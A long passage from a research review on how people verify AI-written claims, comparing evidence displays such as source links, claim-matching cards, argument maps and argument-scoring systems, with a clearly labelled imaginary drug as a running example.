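| Without an explanation | 78% without links, 68% with links | 26% with the article, 19% with passages | 36% |
| With an explanation | 83% without links, 77% with links | 60% | 39% or 32%, depending on the type |

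Having evidence available can't fully explain the difference. Even when participants answering factual questions had links, an explanation raised their acceptance of wrong answers by nine percentage points. But they opened links for only about a quarter of the answers, while more than half of the fact-checkers who had explanations opened every document. An explanation that quotes a document also gives readers something specific to look for, so they can notice when the quotation doesn't support the conclusion. Several fact-checkers reported finding flaws in the AI's reasoning this way.

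Explanations seem to reduce checking even when they don't lead to more errors. The share of fact-checkers who opened every document fell from 83% to between 55% and 57% with explanations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations lowered the share of answers for which people opened a link from 28% to 24%, but the difference could be due to chance. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* similarly took a chatbot's high stated confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

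For a claim record, these results favour putting the source passage beside the claim, with a way to open the full document when the claim is complex. A written justification is riskier, especially if the model that wrote the claim also writes the justification. But none of these experiments directly compared passages with links, or tested whether a separate field for scope limits helps people notice that a claim is too broad.

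Most participants were members of the public doing a short paid task on an unfamiliar subject. Researchers working on a text in their own field, as in the PaperTrail study, know more about the subject and have more to lose from a mistake, so they may check differently.

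## Claim-by-claim evidence in a research editing task

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested *PaperTrail*, a system that compares each claim in a chatbot's answers with the claims in the source papers. The 26 NASA researchers who took part trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary source links, but they kept about as much of an AI-written draft in both cases.

### How PaperTrail matches claims

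PaperTrail uses Gemini 2.5 Pro in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the model reads each paper one paragraph at a time and lists its claims. Each claim must make a single assertion that people can check and understand by itself. A similarity search then finds sentences in the paper that may serve as evidence.
2. When a user asks a question, the model writes an answer of up to 300 words from the papers. A second request splits the answer into claims.
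3. The system selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question, and the model pairs them with answer claims that make the same assertion.

A panel beside the answer shows a teal card for each relevant claim from the papers that the answer includes and a red card for each one it leaves out. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers. If a claim in the answer doesn't match any claim in the papers, the papers may not support it. The table shows how this might work for an answer about the imaginary drug ombradine.

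| Claim in the answer | Claim in the trial report | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ombradine lowers systolic pressure. | In adults aged 40 to 60, ombradine lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo. | Match |
| Ombradine improves sleep. | None | No support found |
| None | Some participants felt dizzy in the first week. | Omitted from the answer |

The first row is a likely match because the model's instructions allow "minor differences in phrasing, specificity, or elaboration", and the model could easily treat the missing age range as minor. A reader who compares the two sentences might still notice it, but a teal card gives little reason to compare them. Some limits may not appear on the cards because the instructions for listing claims exclude descriptions of methods, and papers often state in their methods section who could take part.

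The other two results are also ambiguous. A claim in the answer may have no match because the model invented it or because the first stage missed the matching claim in the paper, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell which. A red card may point to a serious omission, or to something left out because a 300-word answer about several papers can't include everything.

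### How accurately it finds claims

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested claim extraction on 50 passages from each of two datasets. Precision is the share of extracted claims that matched a reference claim, and recall is the share of reference claims that the system found.

| Dataset | Reference claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt | Written by an older language model from paragraphs of papers | 0.69 | 0.62 |
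| BioClaimDetect | Whole sentences that people marked in biomedical abstracts | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The precision figures are probably too low, because neither dataset lists every separate claim. If a person marked "ombradine lowered blood pressure but did not affect sleep" as one claim, PaperTrail would split it in two, and one or both halves might not resemble the original closely enough to count as a match. When the researchers read the unmatched claims from the biomedical abstracts, they found most were valid. Other errors may have raised the figures, because software counted two claims as a match if their similarity score exceeded 0.9, which could include claims that contradict each other.

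More importantly, the researchers tested only extraction. They did not measure how accurately the model pairs claims, although the pairing determines which cards are teal and which are red.

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks papers for peer reviewers. Its evaluation pairs the system's claims with reference claims under a stricter rule, which rejects any pair in which one claim leaves out a condition that could change whether it is true. In an audit of 600 possible pairs, this procedure had 96.4% precision and 94.1% recall. Under this rule, the first row of the ombradine table would probably not be a match.

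To test claim extraction, Yue and colleagues also built fuller lists, with 7,300 claims from 60 papers. FactReview's F1 score was 84.3%. Two general-purpose AI agents scored slightly higher, even though annotators had started from candidates that FactReview's own software proposed, which may have favoured it.

### The study at NASA

The participants in the PaperTrail study were scientists and engineers, and all but two had an advanced degree. They worked with four papers about Mars exploration that they did not know well. In the first task, they edited a 300-word AI-written comparison of the papers. In the second, they edited an AI-written defence of one paper against possible criticism, as if it were their own. They could ask a chatbot about the papers while they worked. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task.

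Each participant used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for the other. In the simpler interface, clicking a sentence in the chatbot's answer showed the exact source text. This is a fairly strong baseline, since many commercial chatbots only link to a page.

| Average | Source links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Share of the draft kept (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
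| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks on evidence | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |

Lower trust is an improvement only if participants had trusted the model too much, and the study did not measure the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Showing people the evidence can raise or lower trust. In experiments by Law and colleagues, participants rated a chatbot whose statements were all correct as more reliable with citations (2.60 on a scale from −3 to +3) than without any explanation (1.10). When four of the ten statements were wrong and the display marked the errors, the rating with citations was 0.77.

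### Whether caution changed behaviour

Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that greater caution did not lead people to rely less on the AI's text. They measured reliance as

1 − LD(*x*, *y*) ÷ max(|*x*|, |*y*|),

where *x* is the draft, *y* is the edited version, and LD is the smallest number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The count leaves out common words such as "the" but keeps "not".

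This measures how much people edited, regardless of what the edits achieved. Suppose a draft has 160 words that count toward the score. One person corrects three wrong numbers and scores 1 − 3/160, or 0.98. Another replaces 40 words with synonyms, corrects nothing and scores 0.75. The first person looks almost completely reliant on the AI but has done more useful work. The researchers did not have anyone judge the edited texts, and they acknowledge that doing so could have shown whether participants removed unsupported claims. They also did not report how many errors the drafts contained, and keeping most of the text was reasonable if there were few.

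The design also separated the evidence from the text that people edited. PaperTrail showed claims and evidence for the chatbot's answers, while the reliance score came from the draft in another panel. To correct a mistake in the draft, participants had to suspect it, ask the chatbot a useful question, check the answer and then apply what they learned to the draft. The study therefore doesn't show how people would edit a draft whose own claims had evidence attached.

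With only 26 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. If each person's two scores were moderately correlated, the spread of scores suggests PaperTrail could have raised or lowered the share of text kept by about ten percentage points.

Another 12 people finished the study, but the researchers excluded them. Some had rushed through without using the interface, some had entered gibberish, and some said delays had stopped them from engaging with the evidence. The researchers made these decisions without looking at the main results, and excluding gibberish makes sense. But ordinary users also rush or give up on slow systems, so the remaining 26 participants were probably more diligent than typical users.

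The researchers offer several explanations for the result:

- Learning a complicated interface may have taken time away from editing.
- Participants may have distrusted the model but relied on PaperTrail to warn them about serious problems.
- Some participants may have edited more and others less, leaving the average unchanged.
- People tend to fall back on quick judgements when they are short of time, and nobody told participants whether their edits had improved the text.

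Time pressure has the most direct support, since more than half the participants mentioned it. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question, although answers to suggested questions appeared immediately. But the suggested time was the same for both interfaces, so time pressure can explain the lack of a difference only if PaperTrail took longer to use.

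The evidence that people reacted in different ways is weaker. The scores for text kept varied more with PaperTrail (a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.21). With source links, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. However, the researchers calculated 66 correlations for each interface, so a few large differences could arise by chance.

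### Unfolding a citation

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang et al., 2025) describes a system that attaches evidence to the text people edit. It extends OpenSciLM, which answers scientific questions with citations. Clicking a sentence splits it into claims, and clicking a claim shows passages from the cited papers. Colours show whether a passage supports or contradicts the claim and whether the evidence is primary (from the paper itself) or secondary (from another work the paper cites). Users can open the paper beside the answer, at the highlighted passage. For secondary evidence, they can often also open passages from the work the paper cites.

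This could help readers recover scope limits that a claim has lost. Suppose an answer cites a review article that says "ombradine lowers blood pressure" and refers to the trial. The review's sentence would count as secondary evidence, and a reader who followed its citation could find the passage in the trial report that gives the age range.

But the labels were often wrong. One of the researchers checked all 61 passages for a single sentence against a strict standard, and only ten were precise evidence with the right label. Most of the others were not precise enough to confirm or refute the claim. In a looser check of 40 passages from the study's tasks, 21 were relevant. The system used GPT-4o, so a newer model might do better.

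The study had 20 participants, nearly all of them graduate students and most with some training in AI. Each edited one paragraph of an AI-written answer with Attribution Gradients and one with other tools. They had to correct the text and add detail for a colleague. The other tools were ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about uploaded papers, and a table from the research tool Elicit that summarised each paper. Two experts judged the edited texts without knowing which tools the participants had used. The last three rows of the table show the judgments of the expert outside the research team.

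| Measure | Other tools | Attribution Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Papers opened per task | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Median time on each visit to a paper | 57 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Facts added | 3.25 | 4.40 |
| Quality of the edited text (1 to 5) | 2.35 | 3.65 |
| Participants who added a false fact | 5 | 0 |

Participants also copied text word for word less often, nine times compared with 33. Seven noticed that the system had mislabelled a passage. None of the mislabelled passages led to a false statement in an edited text, apparently because participants opened the source.

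The study provides much less evidence about correcting errors. The researchers did not plant errors or compile a full list of those already in the answers, so they couldn't calculate what share of the errors people found. They counted corrections, all of which came from people using Attribution Gradients, but the difference was not significant. The reported statistic (*t* = 1.00, with no corrections in the other group) implies that one participant made every correction the outside expert counted. This conflicts with the researchers' notes, which describe three people making the same correction.

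### Why the two studies had different results

The results may not conflict, since one study measured how many words people changed and the other judged what they wrote. A participant could add four facts to a paragraph and still keep most of the original. But several differences in design could also have affected behaviour:

- Attribution Gradients showed evidence for the paragraph that participants were editing, while PaperTrail showed it for separate answers.
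- Participants using Attribution Gradients could go from a claim to the highlighted passage in the paper. PaperTrail's cards showed claims with short extracts. One participant wanted tools "to find the location of specific claims within the papers".
- The developers of Attribution Gradients prepared all the evidence before the sessions, so participants didn't have to wait for it.
- Participants in that study worked on one paragraph while a researcher watched by video, which may have made them more careful. PaperTrail's participants worked alone on a longer text.
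- PaperTrail's comparison interface kept the source text in the same window, while participants in the other study had to move between separate tools. This probably made it easier for Attribution Gradients to come out ahead.

Neither study varied these features one at a time. A useful next experiment would be to attach PaperTrail's cards to the draft itself, plant a known number of errors and count how many of them people correct.

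### Counting the problems that reviewers find

In a study of peer review, Yue and colleagues counted the problems reviewers found. FactReview does more of the judging than the other two systems. It labels each claim in a paper as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, lists the flawed claims first and suggests points a reviewer could raise. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper, one for each row of the table.

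| Help | Known problems found per paper | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| Report from Codex, a general-purpose AI agent | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| Report from FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 |

This works out to 2.6 minutes per problem with FactReview and 17 minutes without help. These figures are similar to audit effort, a measure proposed in the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, but they come from whole reviews rather than from timing the verification of individual claims.

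The improvement is large, but reviewers could find a problem by copying it from the report. The count includes only known problems, so any false criticisms they also copied wouldn't affect it. In another part of the study, after looking at the evidence, participants accepted 84.6% of FactReview's judgements on points missing from human reviews. A reviewer who copied such points without checking would therefore pass on some that the evidence didn't justify.

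Reviewers probably left out many problems too. The 36 papers came from a set of 60 with complete lists of claims, and the study's totals imply that those 60 averaged at least 23 flawed or questionable claims each. If the 36 were typical, people using FactReview reported fewer than half of the known problems. A review doesn't need to mention every small flaw, but the average of 9.4 doesn't show whether the unreported problems were minor or serious.

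## Argument maps of AI reasoning

Systems such as PaperTrail match claims with evidence one at a time. But a conclusion can be wrong even when every claim behind it has a sound source, because the claims may not support it. An argument map is a diagram of a conclusion, the reasons for it and the objections to it, so readers can check each step. Language models can now draw these maps to explain an answer. In an experiment with 204 people, the maps helped readers catch errors in word puzzles but made them worse at judging answers to visual ones.

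### Building a map

Suppose an AI system writes this about ombradine, the imaginary blood pressure drug:

> Ombradine will lower blood pressure in people over 75, because it does in adults aged 40 to 60. In a randomised trial, systolic pressure was 6 mmHg lower with the drug than with placebo. However, many older people take other medicines that may weaken its effect.

Martin Davies, Ashley Barnett and Tim van Gelder explain the usual conventions in a chapter of Blair's *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021). The conclusion goes at the top. Each box holds one claim, written as a full sentence, and lines replace words such as "since" and "however". Premises that work only in combination form a single reason. The paragraph then becomes:

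- **Conclusion:** Ombradine lowers blood pressure in people over 75.
  - **Premise 1:** Ombradine lowers blood pressure in adults aged 40 to 60.
    - **Evidence:** In a randomised trial, systolic pressure was 6 mmHg lower with ombradine than with placebo.
  - **Premise 2 (hidden):** If ombradine lowers blood pressure in adults aged 40 to 60, it also does so in people over 75.
    - **Objection:** Many older people take other medicines that may weaken its effect.

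The paragraph never states premise 2, but two rules from Reasoning Lab's *2.10 Summary*, part of an online tutorial, help to find it. Under the Rabbit Rule, every significant term in the conclusion must appear in a premise, but "people over 75" appears in none of the stated premises. Under the Holding Hands Rule, a term that appears in one premise but not in the conclusion must appear in another premise, so "adults aged 40 to 60" must appear again. The missing premise therefore has to connect the two age groups. Workshop slides from the University of Melbourne (2023) give a simpler case. Someone who wants to ban school uniforms because they are expensive must also believe that we should ban expensive things, which few people would accept once they saw it written down.

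An overgeneralisation often appears on a map as a hidden premise like this one. The map also shows what the objection affects. If the objection defeats premise 2, the conclusion loses its only reason, but the trial result still stands. The rules can't show whether premise 2 is true. Reasoning Lab's *No Danglers* points out that the rules make an argument explicit without guaranteeing that it is a good one.

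### What students gain from making maps

Most of the evidence for argument maps comes from teaching. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course based on mapping. Scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and by 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity. A semester at university without such a course raises scores by about 0.11. The TUM Clearinghouse (2023), which summarises education research, gives an average effect of 0.30 for critical thinking teaching in general.

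These comparisons are across studies with different students. When van Gelder wrote, nobody had run a large randomised trial of argument mapping, and many of the 26 studies were unpublished. The tests are also a problem. *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (van der Brugge, 2018) concludes that most purpose-built critical thinking tests fail to meet the standards for psychological measurement.

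*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) used a better test, the logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission exam. It compared 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week mapping seminar with 56 who didn't. Seminar students improved by an average of 2.6 correct answers, and the others by 0.5 (*d* = 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar group had started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduced the difference in improvement from 2.1 questions to 1.5. A grader who didn't know who had written each essay also gave 15 seminar essays higher ratings, on average, than 44 essays from a lecture course (*d* = 0.87).

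The researchers couldn't assign students at random. The comparison group also had no special training in analysing arguments, with or without diagrams, so some or all of the benefit may have come from the intensive teaching.

These results don't show that reading a machine-made map has the same effect. The Princeton course required at least ten hours of practice a week, and students revised their maps after feedback. Their common mistakes included leaving out important assumptions and treating premises that depend on each other as separate reasons. To correct such mistakes, a student has to work out how the argument fits together. Someone reading a machine-made map doesn't have to do this, and the map may contain the same mistakes. The exam also measured how well students reasoned about new texts without a map, which is a different skill from judging the answer a map supports.

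### How Graphionale makes a map

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, tested what happens when people only read the maps. Their system, also called Graphionale, gives GPT-5.4 a question and an answer. The model then works in two steps:

1. It writes an argument map in which each box holds one claim and each link marks support or objection. Its instructions ask for the fewest boxes that preserve every logical step.
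2. It shortens each claim to a few words, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward", "Statue of Liberty".

Readers can open or close branches and hover over a box to see the full sentence. Because the model receives the answer first, the map gives reasons for that answer even if it is wrong, and doesn't record how a model reached it.

Two people checked 180 maps, 120 for correct answers and 60 for wrong ones. Only five had structural faults, and in each case the fault was too many links. Of the maps for wrong answers, 30 drew a false conclusion from valid evidence, 26 contained false or invented evidence, and 10 left out necessary evidence. These faults almost never appeared in the maps for correct answers, so a careful reader could use them to spot a wrong answer. The maps for correct answers had milder problems: 15 included unnecessary steps, and 10 made claims about fine visual details that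 nobody could reliably verify from the picture.

The team had refined its instructions to the model based on the checkers' findings and written extra instructions for each set of puzzles, so maps of an unfamiliar kind of problem could easily contain more faults.

### Verbal and visual problems

The 204 participants, all in the United States, saw either maps or text and worked on either verbal or visual problems. The text contained the same full sentences as the maps, arranged under headings and bullet points. In the easy verbal problems, participants worked out when someone could have visited a place, given that person's schedule for the day. The hard ones involved the order of seven objects or a series of swaps. The visual problems were Raven's matrices, in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern.

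Each person answered 5 easy and 10 hard problems. After each answer, they saw the AI's explanation and could change their answer. Five of the 15 explanations supported a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues used four measures of trust calibration, which is how well people avoid both overreliance and underreliance. For example, a participant might accept nine of the ten right answers and two of the five wrong ones, and correctly solve two of the three problems where they rejected a wrong answer.

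- Appropriate trust is the share of all answers that the person judged correctly: (9 + 3)/15, or 80%.
- Over-trust is the share of wrong answers accepted: 2/5, or 40%.
- Under-trust is the share of right answers rejected: 1/10, or 10%.
- Error correction is the share of wrong answers that the person replaced with the correct one: 2/5, or 40%.

The table shows the difference between maps and text in percentage points. A plus sign means the figure was higher with maps. The values marked "about" follow from the paper's statistical model, and the paper doesn't report them as significant.

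| Measure | Verbal, all | Verbal, hard only | Visual, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | +5.7 (*p* = 0.064) | −16.5 |
| Over-trust | −14.4 | −19.9 | about +11 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | not reported | +18.6 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |

Argument maps helped people reject wrong answers and find the right ones on hard verbal problems, but not on easy ones. On visual problems, maps impaired calibration at both levels of difficulty.

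The gain in appropriate trust on verbal problems was small, perhaps because maps also led people to reject slightly more right answers. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and these effects had stayed the same, that loss would have roughly cancelled the gain. Maps may still be worthwhile for a fairly accurate system if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

Both groups of participants preferred the format that served them worse, so a developer who relied on user preferences would have chosen the wrong format for each. On seven-point scales, participants given verbal problems rated maps 0.76 points lower than text for satisfaction and 0.72 lower for usability. Those given visual problems rated maps 0.74 points higher for satisfaction and 0.99 higher for engagement. Both groups found maps more demanding, but participants given visual problems spent less time on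 each problem with maps (28 seconds, compared with 37 for text), which suggests that the maps made them feel they had understood more than they had.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the map fits the task. In a verbal puzzle, each box corresponds to a step that the reader can compare with the clues. In a visual one, the reader has to translate sentences about shapes and shading back into the picture. This explanation is plausible, and participants did ask for highlighting on the images, but the experiment didn't test it. The maps also showed shortened claims until the reader hovered over them, while the text showed full sentences from the start, so the missing detail, rather than the layout, could have caused some of the harm on visual problems.

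The benefit on verbal problems may also depend on the reader. In an exploratory comparison, people who said they enjoy demanding thought accepted fewer wrong answers with maps (a difference of 19.5 points), while the others showed no reliable change. Those who enjoy demanding thought also tended to reject more right answers.

All these tasks were puzzles with one correct solution, and each question contained every fact a reader needed. A research report relies on outside sources, and its conclusions are often uncertain. A reader could check "5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty" against the puzzle in seconds, but would have to open the trial report to check the 6 mmHg result. Graphionale's boxes have no fields for a source, an evidence type or scope limits. It's therefore unclear whether its maps would help someone check a literature review.

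### Combining arguments into a score

In Graphionale, the answer comes before the arguments, whereas argumentative language models calculate the answer from the argument map. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim, then gives each one a strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula combines the strengths into a score for the claim, and a claim that scores above 0.5 counts as true. On three sets of claims, the method performed about as well as asking a model directly.

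Let *v* be the claim's starting score. For supporting arguments with strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the combined support is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

The combined attack *A* is calculated in the same way from the opposing arguments. The final score is

- *v* + (1 − *v*)(*S* − *A*) if support is at least as strong as attack
- *v* − *v*(*A* − *S*) if attack is stronger.

For example, the claim that ombradine lowers blood pressure in people over 75 starts with a neutral score of 0.5. One supporting argument is that the drug works in adults aged 40 to 60 (strength 0.6), and another is that it acts on blood vessels in the same way at any age (0.5). The opposing argument is that older people often take medicines that weaken the drug's effect (0.4). Combined support is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70. The next table shows how changes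 to the map affect this score.

| Change | Support | Attack | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| A doctor raises the opposing argument to 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A doctor adds an objection of strength 0.5 to the first supporting argument | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| The model lists the first supporting argument twice | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The second and third rows show how a person can contest the result. The new objection in the third row halves the strength of the first supporting argument, from 0.6 to 0.3, before the formula calculates the claim's strength. The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which treats every argument as separate evidence, so repeating one in different words makes the claim look stronger.

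*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website that works this way. It allows up to four supporting and four opposing arguments for each claim, and a second layer of arguments about those. Users can move a slider to change an argument's strength, add their own arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. The formula then recalculates the score, so a correction has a predictable effect, which isn't guaranteed when a user argues with a chatbot. The paper is a demonstration and includes no user tests.

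In ArgLLM-App, a correction affects only one question. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, which keeps corrections for later cases. A model builds a general map for each treatment from clinical guidelines, attaching conditions such as a patient's age to the arguments. For each new patient, software removes the arguments whose conditions don't apply and calculates a score.

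The team tested ArgEval on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 invented patients. The best version's scores matched 88% of the labels, which came from rules that a cancer specialist had reviewed. The language model behind that version matched 86% when asked directly. Other versions of ArgEval matched as few as 44%.

The matching rule was lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended". If the end points count, a system that always gave 0.5 would match every label. A separate measure of how well the scores ranked the treatments avoids this problem. The best version also did slightly better than the model alone on that measure (0.977 compared with 0.953, where 1 is perfect).

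In a further test, Dejl and colleagues looked at one patient for whom a weaker version had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted the strengths of arguments about one treatment and clarified two definitions that affected the other. Agreement across all 360 patients rose from 80% to 88%. The gain is striking for so few edits, but it comes from a single case that the researchers chose and corrected themselves. A mistaken edit would affect just as many patients, and the researchers leave tests with users to future work.

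### Whether the scores explain the model's answer

The ArgEval paper describes explanations of this kind as "faithful by construction". This is true of the last step, since anyone with the map and the formula can reproduce the score, and changing an argument's strength changes the result in a known way. An ordinary written explanation lacks this guarantee, because a model can give reasons that played no part in its answer.

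But the language model still writes the arguments and sets their strengths unless a person changes them. The map doesn't show why the model gave one argument 0.6 and another 0.4, or what it left out. If the model never mentions that older people take other medicines, the ombradine claim scores 0.90. The explanation accurately reflects how that score was calculated, but the calculation lacks the main objection.

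A claim's final score can depend heavily on the starting score the model gives it, as an example from Freedman and colleagues shows. The claim is that Spain once banned the works of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. The supporting argument has a strength of 0.85, the opposing one has 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. The formula used in the paper's main experiments would give only 0.575 from a neutral starting score of 0.5. The claim needs a starting score of about 0.71 to reach 0.75, so most of the rise from 0.5 would come from the model's initial opinion rather than the arguments. In ArgEval, versions in which the model set the starting score generally did worse than those that started at 0.5.

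In the same example, direct answering and step-by-step reasoning both gave "false", while the argument map gave "true". The map is therefore a different way of reaching a decision and doesn't show the reasoning behind the direct answer. A reader can trust it as a record of the calculation, but still has to check every argument and its strength against outside evidence.

### Editing the argument in GroundWork

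GroundWork, by Vink and colleagues, gives people more control over what enters the map. The software divides arguments into the parts of Toulmin's model and links any parts that come from documents to their source passages. The language model can propose additions, but a person must accept them before they join the working argument.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a researcher enters the claim that a redesigned cancer drug improves patients' outcomes, and GroundWork finds 16 pieces of supporting evidence and four against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the one large trial in patients, tumours shrank in 27.7% of those who received the drug with an existing treatment and 36.0% of those who received the existing treatment alone. The claim depends on the premise that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the papers states. GroundWork marks this premise as inferred,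 and the researcher limits the claim to mice.

A map should expose this kind of lost limit, which adding up the evidence would have hidden. Under the formula for argumentative language models, 16 arguments with a strength of 0.2 have a combined strength of 0.97, which outweighs the 0.94 of four arguments with a strength of 0.5. However, Vink and colleagues wrote the scenario to show what the software can do, so it isn't evidence that researchers would notice the problem.

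The team also showed GroundWork to four experts, in consultancy, product development, law and immunology. Each took part in a guided session of about an hour. The results are only suggestive, because the researchers recruited the experts through their own professional contacts and didn't compare GroundWork with another tool or measure whether it improved anyone's conclusions.

All four recognised the structure from their own work, but said that knowing whether evidence supports a claim doesn't settle how much weight the evidence should get. The lawyer gives a Supreme Court ruling more weight than several lower-court rulings, and the immunologist doesn't treat a paper as established evidence before peer review. A map used for research would need to show such details about the source beside each argument.

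The consultant was reluctant to hand over organising documents, calling it "my way of learning to understand those documents". This fits the evidence from teaching, where students improved by building maps themselves. Vink and colleagues suggest that software could show people a partly built argument and let them make some of the connections, but they haven't tested this.
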